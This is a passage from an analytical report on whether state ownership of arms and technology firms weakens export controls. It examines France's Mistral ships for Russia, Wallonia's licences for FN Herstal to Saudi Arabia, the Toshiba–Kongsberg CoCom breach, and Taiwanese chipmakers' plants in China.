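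Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. The European Union's arms embargo, which took effect that August, exempted earlier contracts, so it did not oblige France to stop its sale of Mistral warships to Russia. But Poland and the Baltic states objected to the sale, and President Barack Obama said Paris should "press the pause button", according to SLDinfo's *The French Mistral* (2023). On 3 September 2014, the eve of a NATO summit, President François Hollande announced that conditions did not allow France to deliver the first ship.

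Three weeks later, when the ship was nearly finished, DCNS applied for the licence to deliver it. On 24 November the government postponed its review of the application. Russia had paid €893 million before it stopped paying in October.

The French government's silence on DCNS's licence for the first ship became an implicit refusal on 25 June 2015, and the government explicitly refused a licence for the second on 4 August. France and Russia signed a settlement the next day. France paid €949.7 million, of which €893 million returned Russia's advances and the rest covered Russian spending on training crews and developing special equipment. Russia had first asked for nearly €1.2 billion, according to del Picchia. It gave up any claim to the ships and let France resell them after removing the Russian equipment.

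Hollande announced on 23 September that Egypt would buy both ships, and DCNS signed the contract on 10 October. The expected price was between €950 million and €960 million, almost exactly what France had paid Russia. Hollande said the resale meant France would lose no money.

De Legge (2015), in *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des finances*, a report for the Senate's finance committee, rejected that claim. DCNS had already spent Russia's advances on building the ships. When it returned the €893 million to the state, the insurance had to reimburse it for construction. Nor would all of Egypt's money go to the state, because part of the price paid DCNS to train crews and to adapt and maintain the ships. The senator's provisional accounts for the state looked like this:

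| Item | € million |
|---|---|
| Paid to Russia | −949.7 |
| Returned by DCNS | +893 |
| Insurance payments to French companies | −1,050 |
| Expected share of the resale to Egypt | +850 to +900 |
| Loss to the state | −207 to −257 |

The final cost was higher, at €409 million according to the Cour des comptes, or about a third of the original contract price. That figure includes the settlement, royalties the state gave up, payments to Naval Group, and the cost of adapting and transferring the ships. SLDinfo notes that it is unclear how the auditors reached it. In 2015 the state's export insurance account ran its only deficit between 2010 and 2021.

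### Who paid for the refusal

Taxpayers bore most of the loss through insurance policies that Coface, a listed private company, ran on the state's behalf and with the state's money. DCNS's policy covered 95 percent of its costs if the interruption counted as force majeure, meaning an event outside the company's control, and 50 percent otherwise. The government later raised the cover for construction costs to 100 percent. The main subcontractor, the shipyard STX France, received full payment for its €661 million share of the work.

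The insurance policy did not cover DCNS's profit. De Legge estimated that the company would lose between €90 million and €146 million, depending on how it settled a dispute with Coface over overheads. Guillou told deputies that the lost margin equalled a year of the company's research and development. As owner of 64 percent, the state indirectly bore about €58 million to €93 million of the company's loss, before tax. This loss from owning shares was small beside an insurance payout of more than €1 billion. If France had sold its DCNS shares before 2014 but insured the contract on the same terms, refusing would have cost it nearly as much.

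Insurance also protected the jobs. The government had decided that DCNS should finish the second ship so that shipyards and subcontractors would not suffer, and del Picchia found no damage to employment. France had shifted a loss that would have hurt workers, and the government politically, to the state budget, where few voters would notice it. It paid Russia on the day of the settlement, before parliament had voted on it, which de Legge considered unconstitutional.

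By September 2015, Guillou had seen no harm to other sales from France's refusal to deliver the ships to Russia. DCNS had sold Egypt a frigate and was in talks in Malaysia and South America. The chair of the deputies' foreign affairs committee suggested that delivering the ships would have ended negotiations on French sales to Poland. But even after France refused, Poland bought American Black Hawk helicopters in 2016 instead of French Caracals, a choice the Cour des comptes attributes to Poland's ties with the United States.

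### Did ownership delay the refusal?

France was slower to stop the Mistral sale than Germany was to stop its arms exports to Russia, but the comparison can't separate the effect of state ownership from the effect of the deal's size. Almost six months passed between the annexation of Crimea and Hollande's announcement, and during that time 400 Russian sailors began training in France. The first refusal came nearly ten months later. Germany suspended all its arms exports to Russia in April 2014, and the same year cancelled a €120 million contract held by Rheinmetall, a company in which it owned no shares. That contract was worth a tenth of the Mistral deal.

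The legal risk of refusing better explains the delay. Neither the agreement between the governments nor the commercial contract let France withdraw on the grounds that Russia's conduct had changed, so a formal refusal could have started two legal disputes, one between the governments and one between the companies. Guillou said DCNS's lawyers expected three or four years of arbitration and penalties of about €1 billion. Postponing the decision gave the government time to negotiate.

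The delay also put the state's own company at financial risk. DCNS still had to carry out the contract, and Guillou estimated that it could have lost €1.5 billion to €2 billion if Russia had terminated the contract and blamed the company. DCNS declared force majeure, which protected it for 183 days, but del Picchia explains that it gained a firm right to insurance money only when the state refused the licence. A government thinking mainly as a shareholder would have wanted to refuse quickly.

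State ownership may have made the settlement easier. DCNS helped the government's negotiator, kept building the second ship after Russia stopped paying, and spent about €140 million in cash between October 2014 and September 2015. A company with only private shareholders might have sued the state or stopped work. But Guillou told deputies that he had a duty to defend the company's interests, and his board insisted on full reimbursement. CNIM, a subcontractor, also stood to recover its costs through its own Coface policy, so insurance may explain the cooperation as well as ownership does.

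The negotiator was Louis Gautier, the secretary-general for defence and national security, whose office also processes applications to export arms, so his office knew what a refusal would cost while the application was pending. It could have known this about any insured company, whether or not the state owned shares in it. The Mistral case gives some support to the view that ownership matters little, but it involved an invasion in Europe and public pressure from France's closest allies, both of which are rare in licence decisions.

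### How regulators treat public bodies and state-owned firms

Studies of other kinds of regulation cover many more decisions and do find that public ownership makes a difference. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) compared publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States, looking at power plants and hospitals under the Clean Air Act and water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act. The publicly owned facilities broke the rules more often, and regulators were less likely to punish them when they did.

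Their explanation starts with the cost of complying. A private company can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, while the manager of a public utility has to persuade politicians to raise rates or find the money elsewhere. A public body also risks less by breaking the rules, because it has no competitors waiting to take its customers and may have political allies who can get a penalty overturned. The regulator, in turn, has less reason to punish a public utility, because a fine falls on the public it is supposed to protect and closing the utility is seldom realistic.

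The differences in compliance between public and private organizations were moderate. In a policy brief, Teodoro and Konisky (2015) charted them on a scale running to 30 percent in either direction, using air pollution data as of August 2012 and drinking water data as of April 2014. Konisky warned against drawing simple conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Public bodies are sometimes providers of last resort and work in harder conditions, which could account for part of the gap.

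Konisky thinks the theory applies to other fields, including privacy and labour law. It fits arms exporters only in part. A utility that can't easily raise its rates has a reason to skimp on compliance that a profitable shipbuilder lacks. The regulators in the study also did not own the facilities, most of which belonged to other governments, such as cities, so the study can't show what happens when an official's own department profits. The argument about penalties applies better to arms exporters, since a fine on a mostly state-owned company also falls largely on the public.

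The study also concerns punishment after the event, whereas a licence is permission given beforehand. Inspections that check whether companies kept to their licences are a closer parallel. France carried out only 21 on-site checks in 2021, down from about 40 a year before 2018, and the Cour des comptes asked for more checks and tougher sanctions. When inspections are rare, a company, whoever owns it, has less to fear from breaking the terms of its licence.

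The European telephone study mentioned earlier comes closer to the dual role because the state both owned the company and regulated it. Edwards and Waverman (2006), in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, followed the 15 countries then in the European Union from 1997 to 2003. High connection rates helped the established operator at its rivals' expense, so a government that owned much of the operator had a reason to want them high.

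Edwards and Waverman scored each regulator on 12 features of its legal and institutional position and found that independence weakened the effect of state ownership. European law already required governments that kept a stake in the operator to separate control of it from regulation. State ownership was still associated with higher rates, which suggests that formal separation alone did not remove the government's influence.

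It is hard to be sure what caused what. A country with a weak tradition of independent officials may write stronger formal protections into law because it needs them, which could make the protections look less useful than they are. Edwards and Waverman used a statistical method, instrumental variables, to allow for this, and their results held when they added other factors and removed unusual cases. An earlier study by Bauer, of the same 15 countries in 2000 alone, also found higher rates under public ownership but no benefit from independence. Edwards and Waverman attribute the lack of a benefit to Bauer's small number of observations, though their own data set is also small, with at most 105 combinations of country and year.

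Both telephone studies link state ownership to favourable treatment but disagree about the remedy. Neither deals with export licensing. Edwards and Waverman attribute the bias to governments with substantial holdings, so their finding may not apply to a passive stake of 9.9 percent. Telephone regulators also published rates that researchers could compare across countries. To run the same test on arms exports, researchers would need to know which applications each government refused and who owned the applicants.

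## Wallonia licenses the exports of its own gunmaker

The Walloon Region, the mainly French-speaking south of Belgium, allows a small version of that test. It licenses the exports of its two best-known arms makers, one wholly owned by the region and the other private. The region owns FN Herstal, which makes rifles and machine guns near Liège. It is the sole shareholder of the parent company, FN Browning Group, so it has a claim on all of FN's profits, compared with Washington's claim on about a tenth of Intel's. The group's turnover reached €934 million in 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *Wallonia to invest an additional €100 million in FN Browning Group*. The Minister-President, who heads the Walloon government, is responsible for export licences, according to the region's economic administration, SPW Economy Employment Research.

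### Machine guns for Nepal

Wallonia bought FN in 1997, when the federal government still licensed Belgian arms exports. The owner and the licensing authority were different governments until 2003.

In August 2002 the federal inner cabinet approved FN's sale of 5,500 Minimi machine guns to Nepal, whose army was fighting Maoist rebels. The war had already killed more than 4,000 people, according to European Sources Online. Magda Aelvoet, the health minister and a Flemish Green, resigned in protest. Foreign Minister Louis Michel, a French-speaking liberal, told Belgian radio that refusing the licence would have been unethical (The Irish Times, *Belgian minister resigns over Nepal arms deal*). The government survived a confidence vote after Prime Minister Guy Verhofstadt assured Aelvoet's party that the guns would not arrive before Nepal's November elections (Nepalnews, *Belgian govt. wins trust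 vote on arms sale*, 2002).

Nepal then cancelled the elections, and its king sacked the prime minister. Michel kept the licence in force anyway, citing a report on the country's political situation, according to AFP's *Belgium maintains contested arms sale to Nepal* (2002). In *Proposition de résolution relative au retrait de la licence d'exportation* (2002), the Flemish deputy De Crem had asked parliament to have it withdrawn. Campaigners also went to court, where the Flemish peace group Vredesactie argued that the sale broke a 1991 law against licences that contradict Belgium's international goals.

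The best-known objectors to the gun exports were Flemish, while the jobs were in Wallonia. Giving licensing to the regions meant that Flemish ministers would no longer have to approve Walloon gun exports or resign over them. Jean-Claude Van Cauwenbergh, then the Walloon Minister-President, welcomed the change in August 2003 because it would end "a certain hypocrisy" between the language communities and let each region answer for its own choices, according to a statement reprinted in the Walloon review Toudi. That summer Belgium became the first country to write the European Union's criteria for arms exports into national law, according to a Belgian diplomat quoted in the same article.

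The regions took over arms export licensing in September 2003, while the federal government kept control of imports and exports for its own army and police (EU Non-Proliferation Consortium, 2018). In 2005 the federal foreign minister, Karel De Gucht, publicly criticised Wallonia for letting a Liège firm help build a weapons factory in Tanzania, because he feared for the peace process in neighbouring Congo. Expatica's *Deal appears to end arms export saga* (2005) reports that the regions then agreed to consult the foreign ministry about sensitive destinations.

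### One minister and a confidential commission

An FN export licence application goes first to the Directorate for Weapons Licences, part of the regional administration. A Walloon decree of June 2012 requires officials to assess it against eight criteria taken from European rules, including human rights and regional stability. An advisory commission then reviews sensitive cases. In 2021 it met nine times and examined 267 files, about 30 per meeting, according to Amnesty International's *Observatoire des armes wallonnes* (2023), a survey of the region's arms trade drawing on official documents and press investigations.

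The commission gives its opinion to the minister in confidence, and the minister can ignore it. "Only the minister decides," Minister-President Elio Di Rupo told the Walloon parliament in November 2019. The minister publishes neither the individual decisions nor the reasons for them. Deputies receive an annual report, often late, and may read interim reports under supervision but not copy them.

The commission's chair, Pascale Delcomminette, runs both the region's foreign relations office and AWEX, its export promotion agency. A second AWEX official has a seat. So the body that is supposed to give the minister independent advice includes people whose main job is to promote Walloon exports, a job they would have even if the region did not own FN.

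### The Saudi licences

Saudi Arabia was for years Wallonia's largest arms customer, though its purchases varied widely. Stiernon (2016), of the Brussels peace research institute GRIP, put its share of Walloon arms exports at 42 percent in 2009 and 7 percent in 2010. In March 2015 a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen. Two years later the federal parliament asked the regions to end their arms trade with the kingdom, and asked the government to stop Belgium's export credit agency, Credendo, from insuring that trade. Credendo says it has insured no new arms sales to Saudi Arabia since 2017.

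The request did not bind Wallonia. In October 2017 the region granted 28 new licences for Saudi Arabia, according to Amnesty International (2019). That December, two Belgian groups, the League of Human Rights and the peace coalition CNAPD, challenged the licences before the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

The court decides whether the minister examined the application properly, not whether Belgium should arm Saudi Arabia. It can suspend a licence quickly while it considers the case, and later annul it. In June 2018 it suspended four FN licences because the Walloon government had not looked carefully enough at how the Saudis would use the weapons. The groups had objected to twenty FN licences, but FN had already made most of the sales (Hope, in *The Brussels Times*). In June 2019 the court annulled several licences, again because the region had not examined human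 rights in the kingdom carefully enough (Van Durme, in *Le Conseil d'État annule les licences d'exportations d'armes wallonnes en Arabie saoudite*).

These rulings had two weaknesses as a check on the region. First, a court can't stop a shipment that has left, and nobody can challenge a licence they haven't heard of, so secrecy helps the exporter. The Brussels Times' *NGOs sue Wallonia for arms sales to Saudi Arabia* reports that the region refused two NGOs' request for the list of recent licences, and that the official commission on access to documents called its reasons "inadmissible". Second, a minister who loses for lack of careful reasoning can write better reasons and grant the licence again.

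Di Rupo's new government promised in September 2019 to grant no licences on new contracts with countries that failed the decree's criteria. The advisory commission thought Saudi Arabia failed them, and by the end of the year it opposed all arms exports there, citing war crimes and repression. Di Rupo described the kingdom as an ally and a stable country in a troubled region. This account comes from the investigative magazine Médor, which Amnesty International quotes at length. Early in 2020 the region reorganised the commission. The official who prepared its files, and who had favoured suspending the Saudi licences, lost his vote. A retired colonel who had advised Di Rupo on defence joined, and so did the second AWEX official. Médor found that within a year the commission had become much more accommodating.

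During the same weeks, Di Rupo announced a refusal. On 6 February 2020, the region confirmed that it had refused a licence for the Saudi air force because of the war in Yemen, and would refuse all licences for the Saudi defence ministry. According to AFP's *Belgian region halts arms sales to Saudi defence ministry* (2020), the Royal Guard and the National Guard would still receive Belgian weapons and ammunition because the region considered them less involved in the war.

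That July, Di Rupo authorised FN and John Cockerill, the private company that makes gun turrets for armoured vehicles, to sell to both guards. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2020), which is not a neutral source on Saudi Arabia, reported that these licences were meant to replace ones the court had cancelled. On 7 August the Council of State suspended one of the six licences, for FN's sales to the National Guard, and left the other five in force (The Brussels Times' *Belgium suspends Walloon arms exports licences in emergency ruling*). According to Press TV, the court ruled that nobody could exclude a "real risk" that the weapons would be used in Yemen or for repression at home.

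The judges also pointed to two critical notes that a minority of the commission's members had put on file after a reorganisation changed its majority. Three groups then sued to annul licences held by both companies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Belgique : Trois associations déposent un recours en annulation*, 2020). On 5 March 2021 the court suspended four more licences under its procedure for extreme urgency (European Sanctions, *Belgian Council of State suspends 4 export licences to Saudi Arabia*, 2021).

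Wallonia now says it has granted no arms licences for Saudi Arabia since 2019. This is hard to reconcile with the July 2020 authorisations, unless the region doesn't count replacement licences as new ones.

### How much the refusal cost

Wallonia licensed arms exports worth €2.6 billion in 2019 and about €660 million in 2021, a fall of almost 75 percent. Belga's *Walloon 2021 arms export lowered by 74% compared to 2019* attributes the fall mostly to the Saudi refusal, but also mentions the end of a very large contract for turrets, which a manufacturer in Canada fitted to armoured vehicles for Saudi Arabia. A breakdown by destination, using the 2019 figures from GRIP (2021), suggests that the end of the turret contract accounted for far more of the fall than the refusal did.

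| Destination | 2019 | 2021 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | €1.9 billion | €171 million | about €1.73 billion |
| Middle East | €331 million | €41.6 million | about €290 million |
| All destinations | €2.6 billion | about €660 million | about €1.94 billion |

North America accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the fall. The Middle East accounts for about 15 percent, and Saudi Arabia for at most that much. (The two add up to more than the total because licences for other places rose a little.)

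But 2019 was an exceptional year. In 2018 the industry was worth €950 million, of which Saudi Arabia bought €225 million, according to AFP. The fall from 2018 to 2021 was about €290 million, and the loss of the Saudi customer could explain up to three-quarters of it. So the refusal and the court rulings did cost Wallonia roughly a quarter of a normal year's business, far less than the 74 percent in Belga's headline.

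FN Herstal seems to have coped with Wallonia's export controls. Amnesty International's *Observatoire des armes wallonnes* (2024) reported that FN's turnover rose 9 percent while that of John Cockerill's defence arm fell 59 percent. In 2024 FN's turnover rose another 18 percent, to €361 million, and the region's largest arms customers were France, Italy and Germany, according to Belga's *Walloon arms exports fell by a third in 2024*. Wallonia loses less by refusing a customer when others are waiting to buy, as European armies were after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

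### The private firm got the same favours

John Cockerill, known as CMI until 2019, did at least as well as FN in getting export licences, which would be unexpected if owning FN made the region lenient. Its turrets were to arm vehicles for the Saudi National Guard, but Géhin (2015) found in *Les transferts d'armements de la Région wallonne en 2014* that the region treated Canada as their destination. North America's share of Walloon licences rose from 19.8 percent in 2013 to 78.3 percent in 2014. The legal scholar Dua counted no Walloon licences for Saudi Arabia in 2020 and 26 for Canada. Amnesty International's *Observatoire des armes wallonnes* (2022) warns that Canada's place as Wallonia's leading customer outside the EU between 2018 and 2020 is misleading because of this practice.

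The region also gave John Cockerill, a company it did not own, money to develop a vehicle for Middle Eastern buyers. Mecar, a munitions maker and sister company of France's Nexter Munitions, needed the Saudi market more than FN did. Di Rupo said Saudi Arabia made up as much as 60 percent of Mecar's trade.

FN and John Cockerill both employ Walloon workers. Together they employed 4,400 people in Belgium in early 2020, many of them in and around Liège. Mampaey (2018), then GRIP's director, described the argument over Saudi sales as a clash between two ethics, human rights and the right to work. The unions argue forcefully for the right to work. In November 2009, during a dispute over sales to Libya, the metalworkers' union wrote to members of the Walloon parliament to defend the licences. Adam and Mampaey (2009) replied in *Ventes d'armes à la Libye* with their own letter, which they copied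 to FN's management.

The comparison is imperfect. John Cockerill's turrets reach the Saudis through another country, so the region could approve them without saying that it was arming Saudi Arabia, which it couldn't do for FN machine guns addressed to the National Guard. The court cases also cluster on FN partly because its licences were easier to attack. Equal treatment also can't rule out that FN helped to shape the region's single Saudi policy, since a government that wanted to keep selling its own guns to the Saudi guards could hardly refuse them a private company's turrets.

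### Flanders

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north, should be a useful comparison because it licenses arms exports under the same European criteria and the same Council of State, but owns no arms maker comparable to FN. Its government reports to the Flemish parliament on the licences it has granted and denied, and publishes a summary (Government of Flanders' *Annual Arms Trade Report 2025*). Wallonia also reports refusals, but slowly. Claustre (2020) complains in *Valeur des licences en hausse, l'Arabie saoudite reste n°1* that it did not present its report on 2018 until February 2020.

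Flemish politicians have found it easier to oppose arms sales, from Aelvoet's resignation onwards, perhaps partly because Flanders has no state-owned gunmaker. But Flemish defence firms mostly make components and electronics that other companies build into larger systems, so the Flemish government rarely faces the choice that Di Rupo faced in 2020. Nobody knows how it would treat a privately owned gunmaker with thousands of Flemish workers. The difference between the regions may come from jobs, products or ownership, and comparing only two regions can't separate their effects.

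### The complaint against FN

In 2023 CNAPD, the League of Human Rights and Vredesactie brought a criminal complaint against FN Herstal, with Amnesty International's support. They accuse it of exporting arms to Saudi Arabia under licences that the region had revoked or the Council of State had annulled, and say the company risked complicity in war crimes in Yemen (Belga's *NGOs launch legal action against FN Herstal over arms deliveries*).

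The complaint is only an accusation, and its seriousness depends heavily on when FN shipped the guns. If FN shipped them while a licence was in force and the court annulled it afterwards, the company may have done what any exporter with valid papers would do. Knowingly shipping after a revocation would be much more serious.

The episode counts against the idea that an owner controls exports better than a regulator. As sole shareholder, the region could have told FN to hold its deliveries until the court had ruled, but in 2018 most of the disputed sales went through before the first judgment. Campaigners, not the region, took FN to a criminal judge.

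### Looser rules since 2025

Wallonia had said since 2020 that it no longer sold arms to the forces of the United Arab Emirates because it feared they would pass the weapons on. The Emirates had breached the arms embargo on Libya, and FN-designed machine guns had turned up with a militia in Yemen that the Emirates trained and financed. But Amnesty found that Di Rupo granted three licences for the country in 2021. His successor, the liberal Adrien Dolimont, licensed sales that Di Rupo had blocked. Opponents sued, and the Council of State suspended several of the permits, according to Belga's *Wallonia aims to relax arms export rules ahead of planned reforms*.

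Dolimont's government also removed Christophe Wasinski, a critical academic, from the advisory commission and brought in people closer to the government. It let officials approve licences for "non-problematic" countries without the minister, which experts told Le Soir was probably illegal. This formally puts some distance between the licences and the politician who leads the gunmaker's owner, the Walloon government, but the officials still work for that government and the minister no longer has to answer for each decision.

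Agoria, the industry federation, wants Wallonia to add a "strategic interest" criterion to counterbalance the European ones. The draft decree that the government approved in 2026 would extend the validity of licences from 18 to 36 months, end the need for a separate licence for every movement of goods, and exempt ordinary parts such as screws and rivets. It would also tighten some controls by requiring more detailed quarterly reports to parliament and adding an emergency power to suspend operations (The Brussels Times' *Wallonia simplifies weapons licensing procedure*).

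The region's interest in the arms business grew during the same period. In 2025 it announced that it would put another €100 million into FN Browning Group and admit no other shareholders. In December, Dolimont met the heads of seven Walloon defence companies, whose exports he also licenses, for a government task force meant to strengthen the region's place in the European arms industry (Gouvernement wallon, *Wallonie : un acteur clé de l'industrie de la défense*, 2025).

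### Which view the case supports

The case is good evidence that a government can be lenient towards an arms industry its voters depend on. Wallonia overrode its own experts, replaced them, and reissued licences after losing in court. There is only weak evidence that it did so because it owned FN. John Cockerill got the same treatment, and its turrets were by far the larger business, though they earned the region no dividend. Of the four views, the case best fits the one that ownership matters little.

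Separating the roles would probably have helped less than its advocates hope. The one time a different government decided on the licence, in 2002, it approved the machine guns for Nepal, although the war there was still going on and the coalition nearly broke up over the sale. But federal licensing made the dispute public. A minister resigned, parliament voted, and the foreign minister had to defend the sale. After 2003 a single minister could decide such cases in private, and nobody outside the region's government had a say until a campaign group found out and sued.

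It was the court's independence from the minister that mattered. The Council of State stopped FN sales in 2018, 2020 and 2021, and some sales to the Emirates after that. It also annulled Di Rupo's ban on arms transit to Israel (The Brussels Times' *Walloon transit ban on Israeli arms annulled by Belgian Council of State*), so it isn't simply an opponent of arms exports.

Ownership can't explain the changes in policy, because the region owned all of FN throughout. It revoked licences for Turkey after the failed coup of 2016 and refused licences for the Saudi defence ministry in 2020, after five years of war in Yemen. It relaxed its policy on exports to the Emirates after the 2024 elections brought in a new Minister-President. Owning FN may have made the region somewhat more willing to approve exports, but the size of that effect can't be determined from a single region whose ownership of the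 firm didn't change.

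## State-linked and private firms under the same controls

Wallonia treated a private company much as it treated the gunmaker it owned, so there was little sign that ownership led to favourable treatment. Cases where companies set out to deceive the licensing authority are a better test of another claim, that an owner knows more about a company's exports than a licensing office does and can stop the ones it dislikes. In the early 1980s, a Norwegian state company and a private Japanese one carried out such a deception together, over the same machines for a Soviet shipyard.

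### CoCom and the two-axis limit

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through the Paris-based Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It had sixteen members in 1987, when President Reagan described its purpose as protecting the West's lead in the quality of its weapons (Reagan Library, 1987). The members agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Each government then licensed its own exporters and decided under its own law whether to punish them.

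The lists covered numerical controllers, the units that steer a machine tool. In 1982 and 1983 a company could sell the Soviet Union a controller that moved a tool along two axes at once, if the controller did not use a programmable computer. Governments could make an exception for three-axis controllers. A tool that moves along more axes can cut more complicated curves, such as those of a ship's propeller blades. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* explains that smoother propellers run more quietly, which makes a submarine harder to track.

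When one member country supplied a part for a machine finished in another, the importing government was supposed to certify that the part was coming to its country and would not leave again without its permission. That government was then responsible for checking the next step.

### How the companies disguised the sale

This account comes mainly from *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988), by the Norwegian historian Olav Wicken. In autumn 1979 a Soviet trade organisation, Tekmashimport, asked a small Japanese trading firm, Wako Koeki, to find a supplier of milling machines. It found Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, which agreed to sell four for $17 million. Each machine was two storeys high, weighed at least 100 tonnes and could move along nine axes at once to shape propellers up to 11 metres across. Wako Koeki had drawn the attention of export control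 officials by trading with Vietnam, so a much larger trading house, C. Itoh, took over the deal.

The Soviet buyers insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, and that both companies supply equipment of a standard that CoCom forbade. Kongsberg's data division accepted and signed a contract worth about $2 million in April 1981.

Kongsberg supplied a controller that could steer nine axes, although on paper it was selling a two-axis model it had designed for Eastern Europe. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese authorities that it was exporting a two-axis machine for civilian work on Leningrad's electricity plants. According to The Christian Science Monitor, Kongsberg employees restored the machines to the forbidden standard after they reached Leningrad.

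In 1984 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four smaller machines without Kongsberg's help. This time it called them drilling machines, and Japan's trade ministry again let them through without question, so a private company could evidently deceive its government without a state-owned partner.

Neither country's customs service could inspect such equipment closely enough to catch the lie. Officials compared one set of company papers with another, and the companies had made sure the papers agreed.

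### A letter from a dismissed trader

The governments learned of the sale from Hitori Kumagai, Wako Koeki's representative in Moscow. His employer had dismissed him, and he reportedly threatened to expose the deal unless Toshiba paid him. When Toshiba refused, he wrote to CoCom in December 1985.

Investigators worked on the case through 1986, and American officials told Norway about Kongsberg's part in it at a CoCom meeting in January 1987. Norwegian officials took the news calmly. Most known cases involved small firms or individual smugglers, and the officials found it hard to believe that two large, respected companies had broken the rules on purpose. Police did not search Kongsberg's archives until 21 March, by which time the story was reaching the press.

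The CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, an officer's personal account, still dates Norway's admission to early 1987 and Japan's to July, after months of delay. State ownership may have helped, since a company can hardly resist a government that owns it outright. But the Norwegian police were working from American information, and they could have searched a private company's files too.

Toshiba's managers resisted the controls. According to Toshiba's own report, as described in the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, a small group of senior people at Toshiba Machine arranged false filings, and employees filed more once the Japanese government began to investigate.

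### What Kongsberg's owner knew

In October 1987 the Norwegian police reported on every controller that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union since 1974. They counted 141 and concluded that the sale of 112 had broken CoCom's rules. Wicken's breakdown suggests that most of the sales were much less serious than the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told* made them seem. It exaggerates the damage by reporting that 140 devices helped the Soviets make silent propellers.

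| Controllers | Number | How serious |
|---|---|---|
| Two-axis | 29 | Legal |
| Programmable, sold 1974–76 | 32 | Sold before CoCom had settled its rules, and the police did not blame Kongsberg |
| Three-axis or four-axis, sold after 1977 | 62 | Governments commonly licensed three axes, but Kongsberg never asked |
| More advanced | 17 | Beyond anything CoCom accepted |

(These figures add up to 140, so they leave out one controller.) The 17 advanced units were exported under three contracts, including the Toshiba deal. Even so, a wholly state-owned company had been breaking the rules for about a decade, and the government learned of it from abroad.

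The Ministry of Industry owned Kongsberg and the Ministry of Trade licensed its exports. Norway still gives the two jobs to different ministries. The government had thus already separated the roles, as the OECD would later recommend, but neither ministry checked the exports. In August 1977 Kongsberg gave the trade ministry a list of its products and wrote that the new controller for Eastern Europe fell outside the embargo. Later applications referred to that list without giving the number of axes. Some employees told police they thought they had a general permission for three-axis controllers, but the police found no trace of one.

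The trade ministry left most of the checking to exporters, and Wicken thinks it probably placed particular trust in Kongsberg, the big state company. If he is right, state ownership weakened the controls without anyone asking for a favour, because officials accepted papers from Kongsberg that they would have questioned from an unknown trader.

The industry ministry seems to have lacked the means or the power to supervise Kongsberg. Former defence minister Jens Christian Hauge had built up the company from the 1950s to raise the rest of Norwegian industry to an international standard, and it had powerful friends in the governing Labour Party. In the early 1960s, military procurement officials had complained that the state's arms companies tended to tell them what to do.

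The owner knew that Kongsberg's data division had hardly ever made a profit and faced closure in the early 1980s. The Norwegian security police had long warned that Soviet buyers looked for companies in financial trouble and pressed them to break the embargo. Together, the losses and the warning were good reason for a shareholder to examine the division's Soviet orders, but nothing in Wicken's account suggests that the ministry did.

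A more active owner might still have missed the deal. The sales department for communist countries and the technicians who went to Leningrad knew about it. The division's managers may have known of the worst breaches, but Wicken found no proof. Directors on the company's main board were several levels above anyone with a reason to mention the deal.

### Punishment at home and in Washington

Norwegian law did not make it a crime to break CoCom's rules, so prosecutors could only charge people with giving the trade ministry false information. At first they charged only Bernard Green, the British head of the sales department, but by October they had charged three people. In Japan, a court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for later supplying parts and software, because the three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale of the machines had run out, according to the Los Angeles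 Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. Both countries then strengthened their laws, according to an American government paper released by the CIA (1987).

Ownership of the companies had little to do with the weak law, the quick repair or the anger in Washington. Senator Jake Garn called the sales the worst breach of Western security ever, and members of Congress proposed banning the companies' products and making Norway and Japan pay for better submarine detection. Some estimated the cost to the US Navy at $20 billion to $30 billion. A researcher at Norway's defence research institute thought the Americans were exaggerating the harm.

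The American press and politicians attacked Toshiba much more than they did Kongsberg, although the Harvard Kennedy School calls Kongsberg "equally culpable". Wicken attributes this to the large US trade deficit with Japan and to Pentagon officials using the case to stop Congress from loosening controls on the re-export of American goods.

Ownership had more effect on what Norway did next. Prime Minister Gro Harlem Brundtland wrote to Reagan promising new penalties and better checks, and the government sent Defence Minister Johan Jørgen Holst to lobby in Washington. The Pentagon had stopped signing new contracts with Kongsberg, which hoped to sell its Penguin missile to the US Navy. The Norwegian government was therefore investigating Kongsberg while trying to protect its sales. It might have done the same for a private company as important to Norwegian defence, but here it was also protecting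 its own property. The trade act that Congress passed in 1988 barred both groups from US government contracts for three years, and banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company.

### TSMC, UMC and a chip plant in Suzhou

Taiwan's two big contract chipmakers, TSMC and UMC, both began with public money and grew out of the same state research institute. When TSMC was founded in 1987, the government put up about 48 percent of its capital and the Dutch company Philips put up 27.5 percent. The state's National Development Fund now holds a little over 6 percent, a smaller share than the US government has in Intel, but it also has a seat on TSMC's board, which a serving cabinet member has sometimes filled. UMC was founded in 1980 and by the early 2000s was in effect a private company, run by its chairman, Robert Tsao.

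Taiwan had long kept its chipmakers from building plants in China. In 2002 it decided to allow a few. The plants could use only 8-inch wafers, an older size, and circuits no finer than 0.25 microns, well behind the best that Taiwanese plants could do. A company also had to be producing in volume on newer 12-inch wafers at home before it could move the older technology abroad.

TSMC applied to build a plant in Shanghai. Taiwan's government approved it in stages, giving final approval in 2004, and in late 2006 relaxed the limit on process technology to 0.18 microns.

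UMC did not apply. Former UMC employees had set up a chipmaker, HeJian, in Suzhou, China, and UMC advised and helped it. UMC said it had invested nothing, though HeJian's owners had offered it 15 percent of their holding company in return for its help. Prosecutors raided UMC in 2005. In January 2006 they charged Tsao and his vice chairman, John Hsuan, with breach of trust and accounting offences, and both men resigned. The economics ministry also fined the company NT$5 million.

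A court acquitted both former UMC executives in the Hejian case in 2007, and the High Court cleared them again in a 2010 retrial (Shen, *Former UMC execs found not guilty in Hejian case retrial*). UMC also got its fine overturned.

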